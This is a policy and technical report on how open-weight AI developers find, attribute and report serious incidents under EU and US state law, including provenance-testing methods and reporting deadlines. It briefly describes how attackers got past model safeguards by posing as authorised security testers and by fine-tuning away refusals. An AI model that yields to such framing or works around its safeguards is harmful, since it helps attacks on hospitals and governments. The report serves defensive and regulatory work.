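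The Code of Practice also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. Publishing the weights meets this requirement for the released version. Evaluators must also receive the version with the fewest safeguards, which the developer may not have released, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can discover that a model gives dangerous help, but they cannot see who has received it any better than the developer can.

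### Indirect ways of finding misuse

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for indirect signals of misuse by studying abuse of comparable hosted systems, monitoring published derivatives, and sharing warnings among companies. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, to which the advice would apply. These techniques "do not close the visibility gap", in the framework's words, but they can reveal whole classes of misuse.

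A developer that hosts its own model can start with the abuse it finds on its own service. For example, its staff may notice several customers asking for help with break-ins while claiming to be authorised security testers. The staff can run those requests on the published model, first with its safeguards in place and then with them removed. If the model gives working help, people with downloaded copies can get it too. The staff then know which signs of the model's output to look for in malware collections and hacking forums, such as a characteristic way of commenting code.

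Monitoring a hosted service can reveal the kinds of misuse to expect from private copies, but not how common they are. If one request in 50,000 on the hosted service concerns ransomware, the developer cannot apply that rate to private copies, because people with something to hide have good reason to avoid a service that keeps records. Some will have moved to a downloaded copy after the host closed their account. A developer without a hosted service has to rely on other companies' findings. In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of how people misuse their models. It found no such reports from Meta about its frontier models, although Meta does report on influence operations on its social networks.

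A developer can directly examine derivatives of its model on model-sharing sites. It can list the uploads that name its model as their base, search for others advertised as "uncensored", sort both by number of downloads, and test whether the most popular ones give dangerous help. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and researchers have found variants trained for malicious tasks. No developer could test them all thoroughly, but the downloads may be concentrated in a few. Tse and colleagues point to research that maps public repositories into a searchable atlas, which would make the derivatives easier to list.

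This search shows which derivatives are available, not whether they have caused harm. A popular derivative that explains how to write malware is a reason to reassess the model's risk, but it is not a serious incident until it contributes to a harm. Download counts are even less informative because they don't distinguish hospitals from criminals. Casper and colleagues reported more than 3 million monthly downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face. The search also misses copies that circulate privately, and it can miss an upload whose maker has renamed the model and omitted its origin. Fingerprints in the weights can sometimes identify such an upload.

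Companies that host the model for others are better informed. A developer can ask them to pass on suspected serious incidents and new patterns of abuse, with customers' identities removed. The Code of Practice anticipates such agreements, provided they protect sensitive information and comply with EU law. These agreements will probably be most useful for the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so many users will probably rent a hosted version instead of running the model themselves.

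A permissive licence lets any company host the model without asking the developer, so a host may have no agreement with the developer to honour. An agreement also wouldn't cover a customer who rents a bare machine and installs the weights on it. The cloud company can see that the processors are busy, but usually not what they are working on.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, suit open-weight models well because researchers can examine the model's internals and use the same tools as an attacker. Someone who finds a phrase that reliably makes the model ignore its operator can report it before it causes an accident. But a criminal who finds the same phrase will not claim the reward, so a bounty cannot show whether the flaw has already done harm. A bounty report can still help the developer recognise the flaw when it later receives a report of an unexplained accident.

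A public reporting form costs little and can also serve as the public contact point that California's law requires. New York's law will require one too, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A patient who gets bad advice from a clinic's chatbot hardly ever knows which model it runs on, but the company that built the chatbot does. The form should be easy for such companies to find, and should ask for the product, the exact model file, the date and a copy of the output.

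Warnings also come from security firms and national cyber agencies, which investigate attacks on their clients and on public bodies and so see the victim's side, which a developer otherwise never sees. A developer needs established contacts with them. Z.AI told the Future of Life Institute that it had set up contacts with the relevant government agencies for separate areas of risk, such as biology and cyberattacks, and could communicate with them within 24 hours. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but the institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice. The agreement covers threats to public safety and national security, so a single injury caused by a faulty product may never be shared through it.

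### Attacks involving open-weight models in 2026

The best-documented recent case comes from CrowdStrike, an American security firm. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, four previously unreported groups used versions of Anthropic's Claude and DeepSeek's open-weight models in attacks between May and August. One group compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. Others reached government targets in Brazil and Colombia. All four found ways to run the models unattended for fairly long periods, and they often got past safeguards by describing the work as authorised security testing.

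The groups had left their own servers open to the internet, which let CrowdStrike's researchers study their activity and see which models they were using. The findings became public on 21 October, about five months after the first attacks and about two months after the last. If the attackers had secured their servers, investigators might still have found the break-ins but would have had much more trouble identifying the models.

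How much DeepSeek could have known depends on where the models ran. If a group used DeepSeek's own service, the company had records it could have searched. If the group ran the weights on a rented machine, the best evidence was on the servers that CrowdStrike happened to find. The groups used Claude, a hosted model, for most of the work, so another company held logs that might have exposed the same campaigns. Cooperation between developers would help in such a case, including between a developer of hosted models and a rival that publishes weights.

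Two earlier reports also concern DeepSeek. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026), published on 31 July, describes how a Chinese-speaking attacker used its models to direct cyberattacks on organisations in Asia. *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Bloomberg, 2026), published a few weeks later, cites researchers who linked DeepSeek to state-affiliated Chinese groups. These groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine tasks to AI and using it to develop advanced malware.

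The increase doesn't prove that AI caused the additional attacks, since the groups may also have grown or received new orders. A developer also cannot file an incident report about a trend. It would need a particular attack with a date and a victim, and would probably have to ask the researchers for those details. Reading the news is only the first step of the review that Measure 9.1 describes. The developer then has to contact the security firm to find out whether any of its cases meets the legal definition of a serious incident.

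Misuse can also surface through the material it produces, as it has with child sexual abuse material. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic material of this kind, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and works to remove them. Investigators start with the images and the places where people share them, so they can establish which family of models offenders prefer without access to the offenders' computers. They seldom learn the details of a single incident this way, and many image generators are probably too small to count as systemic-risk models in any case.

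### Who has to tell the developer

No rule in the EU or the three American states requires a company that builds on published weights to tell the model's developer about a serious incident. The AI Act requires a series of notices for high-risk systems, but none of them has to go to the developer.

Suppose a bank screens job applicants with software built on a downloaded model, and the software rejects people on a large scale because of their ethnicity. Under Article 26 of the Act, an organisation that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system it uses must inform the system's provider first, then the importer or distributor and the national authority. Under Article 73, the provider, here the software company, must also report to the authority. Because the developer of the weights is neither the bank's supplier nor an authority, it will hear of the incident only if the software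 company chooses to tell it or an official asks it a question.

Because of the Digital Omnibus, even that chain does not start for this type of software until December 2027. Until then, national authorities will not have a regular supply of reports from which the AI Office might notice that five failed products were built on the same weights. Model developers would not have received direct notice even without the postponement.

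In the meantime, signatories have to build their own reporting channel, and the obvious place to announce it is the download page, next to the licence. A company that downloads the model there will have been shown the reporting address, but someone who downloads a modified version from another page may not have been. Tse and colleagues report that restrictions on a model's use do not reliably survive when people upload modified versions, and a reporting address is likely to disappear in the same way. A licence can also require commercial users to report incidents, but the developer could hardly enforce this term against an anonymous company, as it could against a known one.

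Since July 2026, providers of AI systems built on someone else's general-purpose model have also been able to complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken its obligations under the Act, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves, explain why they qualify as downstream providers and give enough information for the Commission to assess the case. The Commission handles complaints in confidence.

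Suppose a software company in Lyon tells a model's developer that the model's dosage advice has contributed to a death. The developer never replies, and the company has reason to think the developer never told the AI Office. The company can complain to the Commission, but only about a breach of the rules by the developer, and an accident alone is not a breach. The developer may first learn of the complaint when officials ask why it stayed silent. The patient's family cannot use this channel, and neither can a hospital that merely uses the software. The Commission also runs a whistleblower tool that accepts anonymous reports from people who work with a provider or with an organisation using AI. A nurse or an engineer might use it, but their reports also go to the authorities rather than to the developer.

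*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a portal where members of the public and frontier developers can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Under the state's law, a report includes the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Few victims could supply the reasons, which may depend on whether a human supervised the model or whether it had evaded someone's control.

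New York will open a similar channel when its law takes effect. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, the responsible body is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires this office to review every report from a developer but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. California's law makes the same distinction.

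Neither state has to forward a report from a member of the public to the developer concerned. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies, and California's may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, so a developer cannot obtain them that way. Both will publish yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028, but they will anonymise and combine the incidents. A developer could read that someone had reported an attack with a downloaded model and still not know that the model was its own. An official investigating a report may well contact the developer, but does not have to.

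### Whether the developer has to look

EU law requires providers to look for incidents, though how far this duty extends is clearer for signatories than for others. Article 55 requires providers to keep track of serious incidents as well as document and report them. On a narrow reading, tracking begins once the provider knows that an incident has happened. Recital 115 gives this reading some support because it refers to keeping track of "the incident" after a model has caused one. On a broader reading, the provider must also have some means of noticing incidents.

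The broader reading is more convincing, since tracking would otherwise add little to documenting. It also fits the provider's separate duty to assess systemic risks from the model's use. Signatories to the Code of Practice have accepted it in any case. They recognise in the Code that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they hear of it, so they need arrangements in place beforehand. How much monitoring is enough remains unsettled. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* records that the AI Office and signatories discussed on 17 July how information about real-world use could support monitoring. It mentions no minimum standard for models that people download.

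The state laws are weaker on this point. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's runs from the day the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Neither law requires smaller frontier developers to search for incidents. Whether large developers must search depends on what their own safety frameworks promise. For example, a commitment to review malware reports every week creates a duty to search, which a commitment only to read incoming mail would not.

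New York's wording makes it risky for a developer to ignore reports it has received. If a security firm sends a full account of an attack to the address the developer is required to publish, the developer has probably learned the facts, even if no one there has concluded that an incident occurred. California's word "discover" leaves more room for argument, but a developer that opened the message and set it aside would still find it hard to claim that it had discovered nothing.

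A developer that avoids looking for incidents can save the cost of investigating and avoid bad publicity in the short run. It can also report later, or not at all, because the code's deadlines start when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. Suppose two companies publish similar models. One employs analysts who find a dozen probable incidents in a year and report them all. The other has no such analysts and reports one incident, after reading about it in a newspaper. Anyone who only counts reports will think the second company's model is safer.

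The same distortion affects comparisons between open and hosted models, because hosts can find misuse that nobody outside would notice. A low number of reports about an open-weight model may mean that people seldom misuse it, or only that few people are watching. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers it examined, including Meta. At the time, outsiders had little way to tell which explanation was right.

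Signatories have less to gain from ignorance, because failing to monitor departs from the code even if no incident is discovered, and the AI Office can ask for records of how they kept their commitments. Every developer also risks outside discovery. Security firms publish what they find, and a company that learns of an incident with its model from the press has to start investigating while officials and journalists are already asking questions. But a developer that has not signed the code and hosts nothing probably has the strongest incentive not to look, because there is little chance that anyone will prove it should have known.

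### How much more to ask of developers

Developers of open-weight models have a serious argument that the law should not require more of them. Software that sent logs back from private machines would destroy much of the value of open weights for users with sensitive data, and anyone with bad intentions would remove it first. Tse and colleagues say that methods for monitoring released open-weight models are underdeveloped, and that developers acknowledge this. A small company might spend a great deal on searching forums and learn little. On this view, hosts, police and security firms should look for incidents instead, because they are closer to the harm.

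This is a good argument against compulsory logging. It is a much weaker argument against monitoring the public sources in Measure 9.1, because reading security reports, watching the most popular derivatives and answering mail require no access to anyone's computer. A developer also knows how the model tends to behave, which the police do not, and can test within hours whether the weights produce the kind of code that investigators found. The Code of Practice also lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for support with monitoring. Tse and colleagues, who include an open-weight developer, recommend monitoring a model's impact through the available feedback channels even for releases in their lowest risk category.

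How far a developer must go to investigate an ambiguous public report probably depends on the developer's size and how widely its model is used. A security firm may write that malware used "a DeepSeek model" or "a Llama variant" without giving a version. Any developer should be expected to ask the firm for details, which takes little effort. Buying access to private malware collections, or paying investigators to enter closed criminal forums, is expensive, and for a company with a few dozen employees it may be out of proportion to what it would find. The expense seems easier to justify for a company with billions in revenue and a model that thousands of businesses have built on.

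## Establishing which model was involved

A developer has to report a harm only if its own model played a part or, under the Code of Practice, if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model did. Without logs, the developer of published weights may have only a harmful output and a guess about which model produced it.

The company that runs the model may be unwilling or unable to identify it. Some companies sell a downloaded model under their own brand and would rather not say whose it is. Others don't know, because their supplier took a fine-tuned version from a model-sharing site. A popular base model can have thousands of derivatives. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed in many stages, frequently across several jurisdictions.

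Labels on these derivatives can be wrong. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) reports several models on Hugging Face whose listed parent may be wrong, and an apparent mistake in a research benchmark. The benchmark listed an Nvidia model as a descendant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's own page gives its parent as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek made that parent by training a Qwen model on the output of R1, so an investigator who saw "DeepSeek" in a file name might contact the wrong company.

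### What investigators have to work with

The strongest evidence is the weights themselves, which police may seize or a cooperative company may share. An investigator can compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that is in practice unique to its contents, and compare it with the hash of the published version. A match shows which model was on the machine. But any change to the weights breaks the match, as Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces*, so identifying a modified model requires a comparison that allows for differences.

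Configuration files and logs are weaker proof of a model's identity than its weights, because anyone can rename a model or edit a text file. A configuration file usually names the model and its settings, and a log may record prompts and answers with their times. Logs can therefore show that the model was running during the attack, which weights cannot.

Behaviour alone is the weakest evidence of which model was involved. Investigators may be able to query a running service, or they may have only some text that the model produced. After an accident, the faulty product is often still available and its operator has reason to cooperate, but after an attack investigators may have only a phishing email.

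### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the fine-tuned model stays much closer to its parent than to a model trained from scratch. Ritch's method, Spanner, expresses this closeness as a distance. It needs the full weights of both models but does not run either.

For each layer, Spanner first combines the weight matrices that work together. This cancels out differences that have no effect on the output, such as the order in which a file stores the model's internal units. It then re-expresses the result in terms of the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies, which makes models of different sizes comparable. Each model's layers now span a subspace, the high-dimensional equivalent of a plane, and the distance D is the angle between the two subspaces:

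D = arccos( ⟨P_A, P_B⟩ / (‖P_A‖ ‖P_B‖) )

Here P_A and P_B are the projections onto the subspaces of models A and B. The distance is 0 for identical models and close to π/2 (about 1.57) for independent ones. Two separate training runs of one small model on nearly identical data produced models 1.55 apart, so training on the same text does not make two models look related.

Ritch tested the method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs from an existing benchmark. At a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, it detected 58 of the 60 related pairs. One of the two misses was the apparently mislabelled Nvidia model, so the method may well have been right. The other was a small Llama model made by cutting down a larger one and retraining it at length. An earlier method, AWM, found all 60, but its developers had also assembled the benchmark. AWM works only for models that share a tokenizer, the component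 that splits text into tokens.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. One percent of 90 pairs is less than one pair, and a test with no false alarms in 90 attempts could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3%. A developer that wants to rely on a 1% rate should try the method on many more unrelated models first.

Casper and colleagues warned that mapping all the models on a platform would take millions of comparisons. Ritch estimates that comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another, almost 500,000 pairs, would take about 17 hours of computing and cost about $30, excluding downloads. A developer could therefore compare a seized model with all the popular derivatives of its own model to find the closest match. Because Ritch's code is public, a hospital that does not want to hand over its modified model could run the comparison itself and send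 only the result.

The distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model descends from which, though release dates will often settle that. Spanner also does not detect distillation, because a distilled model does not inherit its parent's weights. In tests on language models of about 30 million parameters, Thakur and Khoury's weights-only method scored every true descendant higher than every independent or distilled model. The method also correctly sorted ten public models of the LLaMA-2 design into three relatives and seven unrelated ones, but it requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same layer width.

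Developers often train several sizes of a model separately and release them as one series. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied more than 110 pairs of models and found that earlier methods of comparing weights often could not distinguish models in the same series from unrelated ones. Their own measure, which tracks how the overall magnitude of the weights varies from layer to layer, did so better. Recognising the series identifies the company but may not establish which duty applies, because the largest model in a series may count as a systemic-risk model while the smallest does not.

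Investigators can also run two models on the same inputs and compare their activations, the intermediate values inside the network. One such method, REEF, detected only 30% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate on the benchmark Ritch used.

### Fingerprints planted before release

To help identify a model later, a developer can train a distinctive habit into it before publishing it. Older methods teach the model to answer a secret phrase with a secret reply. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses sentence structure instead. The developer chooses a subject, such as medical diagnosis, and writes private templates for how a conclusion connects its parts, such as the clinical evidence and the diagnosis. The developer then fine-tunes the model on an equal mix of ordinary examples and answers that follow the templates. The model learns to use these structures within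 the chosen subject and seldom elsewhere, but its wording can still vary.

To test a suspect service, the developer asks 100 questions that it kept out of the training and counts the answers that fit a template. It needs no access to the weights. An unmarked model should fit by chance in at most 2.95% of answers, about 3 in 100. For M questions, a chance rate p₀ and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is:

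M·p₀ + √((M/2)·ln(1/α))

With α set at 1 in 1,000, this gives 2.95 + 18.6, which rounds up to 22. The developer declares a match only if more than 22 answers fit. Sun and colleagues detected the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of model and condition they tried, and in none of the unmarked models. The models in their main comparison had 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the result still needs confirmation on models large enough to fall under the EU duty.

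This method does not work for models released without a fingerprint. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025 and found no mention of provenance techniques, though some developers may have used them without saying so. The templates are also secret, so an authority would need the developer's cooperation to run the test, and a developer that did not want to know the result could choose not to run it.

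A match does not prove that the suspect has the developer's weights either. In the experiments, a distilled model exceeded the threshold even when only 5% of its training answers came from the chosen subject. A developer that finds its fingerprint should therefore ask for a comparison of weights where possible.

### Watermarks in generated text

A watermark could identify a model from a phishing email or ransom note alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the standard design in their survey, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*. A secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software that generates the text slightly favours the green ones. Readers should not notice the difference, but someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens and test whether there are more than chance would produce.

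Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Unmarked text would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. The count is 4.2 standard deviations above that average, and fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach it by chance. Short messages give much weaker evidence. A 60-token ransom note with the same share of green tokens would contain 39, which is only 2.3 standard deviations above average, and more than 1 in 100 unmarked notes would reach that count.

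Whoever runs a downloaded model also controls the software that chooses each token, so the developer has to train the preference for green tokens into the weights. Sun and colleagues tested a recent method of this kind by Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues, which limits the watermark to a chosen subject. Sun's team detected the watermark in all three models under default settings, but missed it in the Llama model at two settings that made the choice of tokens less random.

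No standard benchmark measures how well watermarks survive realistic combinations of changes to a model, according to Casper and colleagues, so these results do not give a general detection rate. A clear watermark in a long text is good evidence that a model was involved, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it was not. Without a watermark, investigators can still examine style. Liu and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguish major model families by word choice, but this method is rarely precise enough to identify one derivative among thousands.

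### Tests that need only queries

Some tests work on models that nobody marked in advance, and investigators only need to be able to put questions to the suspect model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses shared mistakes. Unrelated models may both answer an exam question correctly, so a shared right answer is weak evidence of a link. If two models consistently choose the same unusual wrong answer, common ancestry is a better explanation. Scholars use copying errors in much the same way to work out how old manuscripts are related.

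From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, *Stemma* selects 40 to which the source model consistently gives the same wrong answer, one that an unrelated model seldom gives. It asks the suspect model each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the source model's. In one illustration, Qwen-2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model from the same company, agreed with Qwen-2.5-7B on 10.

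Building the test requires the source model's internal scores for each option, which anyone can obtain from published weights. A security firm or the AI Office could therefore run it without asking the developer. Querying the suspect model takes less than a minute.

Across 770 pairs, *Stemma* detected 87.8% of related models at a 1% false-alarm rate. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions, and the unrelated ones included models from the same company. In a second trial with different system prompts, document searches and output settings, it detected 93.5%. Zhang and colleagues assumed that nobody had adapted the suspect model to evade the test, which is more likely to be true of a hospital's supplier than of a criminal. They advise against basing attribution on the score alone.

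The same study shows how much error rates depend on test conditions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which compares the next words that two models predict, had reported that over 90% of its matches were correct and that it found 80% of related pairs. On Zhang and colleagues' pairs, it detected 19.4% of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Many suspect models had received their questions in a chat format, which the base models they were compared with did not use. When every model received plain text, the best of the older tests detected 81.6% of related pairs, and *Stemma* detected 89.8%.

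The methods also differ in how well they work after the model has been changed, for example by compression. Compression here means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, or pruning, which removes some weights.

| Method | After fine-tuning | After merging | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison (Ritch); unrelated models are about 1.57 apart | Distance of 0.018 after 100 training steps | About 0.14 from each parent after an even merge, but up to 0.81 with one method | 0.02 at 8 bits, 0.26 at 4 bits, 0.53 at 3 bits |
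| Planted fingerprint | Still detectable (Sun and colleagues) | Close to 100% success for another design, *KinGuard* (2026), while two older fingerprints quickly vanished | Still detectable (Sun and colleagues) |
| Text watermark (Casper and colleagues) | Can become undetectable | Can become undetectable | Can become undetectable |
| Query-only test (Zhang and colleagues) | Part of the 87.8% average | Part of the 87.8% average | Part of the 87.8% average |

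A merged model can also match two developers' models at once, so both developers may have grounds to suspect that their model was involved. Casper and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to measure how much each parent model contributed.

### How much a match proves

The probability that a flagged model is a true derivative depends on how likely it was to be one before the test, as well as on the test's error rates. This holds even for a test that detects 95% of true derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of other models.

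In the first case, a clinic's chatbot has given a fatal dosage, and the developer knows that about one in five such products uses its model, so the prior chance is 20%. Out of 1,000 such products, 200 would be derivatives, and the test would flag 190 of them. It would also flag 8 of the other 800. About 96% of flagged products (190 of 198) would therefore be derivatives.

In the second case, the developer has no lead and tests suspicious services at random, 1% of which run a derivative of its model. Out of 10,000 services, 100 run a derivative, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 99 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 194 flagged services, about 49%, run a derivative, although the test and its result are the same as before.

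The false-alarm rate matters more here than the detection rate. If the test detected only 88% of derivatives, the two results would change only slightly, to about 96% and 47%. If it wrongly flagged 3% of other models instead of 1%, the results would fall to 89% and 24%. The small number of unrelated pairs in some trials is therefore a serious weakness.

The Code of Practice does not attach a percentage to "reasonable likelihood". A 96% chance surely meets the standard for the model's identity. A 49% chance is less clear, but the word "suspect" suggests that a signatory does not need to think involvement more likely than not. If someone has died, it is safer to report and state the doubt. If the harm is less certain, it makes sense to search quickly for more evidence first.

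One more piece of evidence can change the probability considerably. Suppose investigators in the second case find a configuration file naming the model, and such a file is ten times as likely to turn up if the service uses that model as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 95:99 to 950:99, a probability of about 91%. This calculation works only if the new evidence is independent of the test. A second set of similar questions would add much less, because a model that resembled the source by coincidence might well do so again.

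In the clinic case, a negative result would reduce the chance that the model was involved from 20% to just over 1%. With *Stemma*'s measured detection rate, the chance would still be about 3%, which might justify another test after a death.

The standard also covers whether the model contributed to the harm. If a developer is 96% sure that the clinic used its model, but sees only a 10% chance that the chatbot's answer affected the dose, the overall probability is below 10%. The clinic's records would then be more useful than a better provenance test.

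### What a match leaves unknown

A match identifies a family of models but shows little about how anyone used the copy. It doesn't recover the prompts, which might show whether a user asked for ransomware or a harmless script. *Stemma* works under many system prompts and settings because it is largely insensitive to them, so a match can't show which ones were in place. It also doesn't identify the documents the software gave the model or the tools the model could use.

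It may also be unclear whether the safeguards were intact. Identifying the original model does not settle this, since Zhang and colleagues' benchmark rightly counts a version of Qwen3 with its refusals removed as a relative of the original. Measuring the distance between weights does not settle it either. In Ritch's tests, 100 steps of fine-tuning changed a model's weights slightly less than harmless 8-bit compression did, yet Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps can be enough to undo safety training. Investigators who have the weights should test directly whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. A failure to refuse does not prove bad intent, since Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken safeguards by accident.

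These gaps matter because a match alone does not establish the root cause, which the report has to explain. If investigators have the weights and the logged prompts, they can run the clinic's conversation many times on the original model and on the altered copy. If both models often give the wrong dose, the fault probably lies in the published weights. If only the copy does, the modification is the more likely cause. If neither does, investigators should examine the documents and software around the model.

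## Meeting the deadlines and writing the report

Once a developer has linked a harm to its own weights, it usually has two to fifteen days to tell an authority, and it rarely knows all the facts by then. The exact deadline depends on the law, the type of harm and when the developer knew enough for the reporting period to begin.

### What starts the clock

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the reporting deadline is counted from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, not from when the harm occurred. If criminals attack a bank in January and the developer first learns in June that they used its model, the count starts in June.

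The wording of the deadlines is awkward for published weights. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report, but the days are counted from when the developer becomes aware of the involvement, and a developer without logs may never be certain of it. On a strict reading, the count would start only once the developer had confirmation, so it could delay the report by delaying its tests. It is safer to count from the day the suspicion becomes reasonable. The days are presumably calendar days, because the code specifies "business days" elsewhere.

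The AI Act itself sets no deadline in days. Providers that have not signed the code must report "without undue delay". If one of them took a month to report a death, it would probably have to explain why it needed three times as long as the code allows signatories.

California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery of the critical safety incident, but the law does not define "discovery". The New York State Senate's amending bill gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer therefore cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion.

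In both states, the developer's knowledge has to cover every part of the definition. For a cyberattack, the developer has to know both that the damage is catastrophic and that no human was meaningfully in charge. The duty also covers only the developer's own models, so the period can hardly begin before the developer has some reason to think the model was its own.

Suppose a newspaper reports that criminals used "an open-source AI model" to shut down a hospital, and the developer knows nothing more. None of the three deadlines has begun, but a signatory should still contact the newspaper's sources.

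Now suppose the article names the developer's model and quotes a security firm that has examined the attackers' server. A signatory probably has a reasonable suspicion and should count its deadline from the day its staff read the article. New York's 72 hours would begin only if the article also contained solid facts about the scale of the damage and the absence of human control, which few early articles do. In California, the developer could argue that it had discovered only an allegation, but that argument becomes less convincing each day it doesn't call the firm.

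Whichever rule applies, the developer should record when each piece of information arrived. The Commission's template for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for when the company detected the incident and when it realised it had to report the incident. The code's list for general-purpose models includes neither date, but a developer can put both in its account of events so that officials can check whether it met the deadline.

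### The deadlines

| Rule | First report due | Counted from | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU code: death | 10 days | Same | Same |
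| EU code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same | Same |
| EU, providers outside the code | Without undue delay | Not specified | Not specified |
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Amended report optional |
| New York | 72 hours | Determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Amended report optional |
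| California and New York, where the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk | No separate follow-up |

If a single attack causes several of the harms on the code's list, the first report is due by the shortest of their deadlines. The code allows delay only in "exceptional circumstances". If the same derivative is used against five hospitals in a fortnight, the signatory may cover all five attacks in the reports on the first, provided it meets the first attack's deadlines. The code suggests that small companies might be excused from some reporting commitments, but its section on serious incidents makes no exception for them.

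In California and New York, the 24-hour disclosure goes to the appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police or a public safety agency. It applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it mostly concerns harm that is still spreading. Neither state's law makes clear whether the disclosure replaces the ordinary report, so a careful developer would send both.

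The EU updates continue until the incident is "resolved". Under the code's glossary, this means the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. An incident can therefore count as resolved while copies of the harmful derivative are still in use. This rule is sensible because otherwise hardly any incident with published weights would ever be resolved, but it also gives the developer a reason to call modest measures sufficient. If the AI Office disagrees and the incident stays open for a year, the developer must submit about 13 updates.

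### The nine items in the EU report

The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) adds that the Commission expected the template to make reporting more consistent and transparent. The template's fields follow the nine items in Measure 9.2 of the code. The law firm act legal notes that, unlike the template for high-risk systems, it has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final, so the developer should state which it is at the top.

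The table shows how much of each item a developer can normally supply when the incident involved a privately run copy.

| Item | Can the developer fill it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | In part | Victims know when the harm began, but seldom when the attackers started work. Approximate dates are acceptable. |
| 2. Harm and victims | In part | Press reports and victims' statements usually cover the harm but may leave out individuals. |
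| 3. Chain of events | In part | The victim can describe what happened on its own systems, but not what the user did with the model. |
| 4. Model involved | In part | Tests can often identify the original model. The exact derivative usually requires the file. |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Yes | The developer describes whatever it has, including weak evidence. |
| 6. The developer's response | Yes | The developer knows what it has done and plans to do. |
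| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Yes | This requires judgement, not access to the copy. |
| 8. Root cause, with the model's outputs, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented | Hardly ever | The evidence is on someone else's machine, if it still exists. |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring | In part | The developer can report on public derivatives and on abuse of its own hosted service. |

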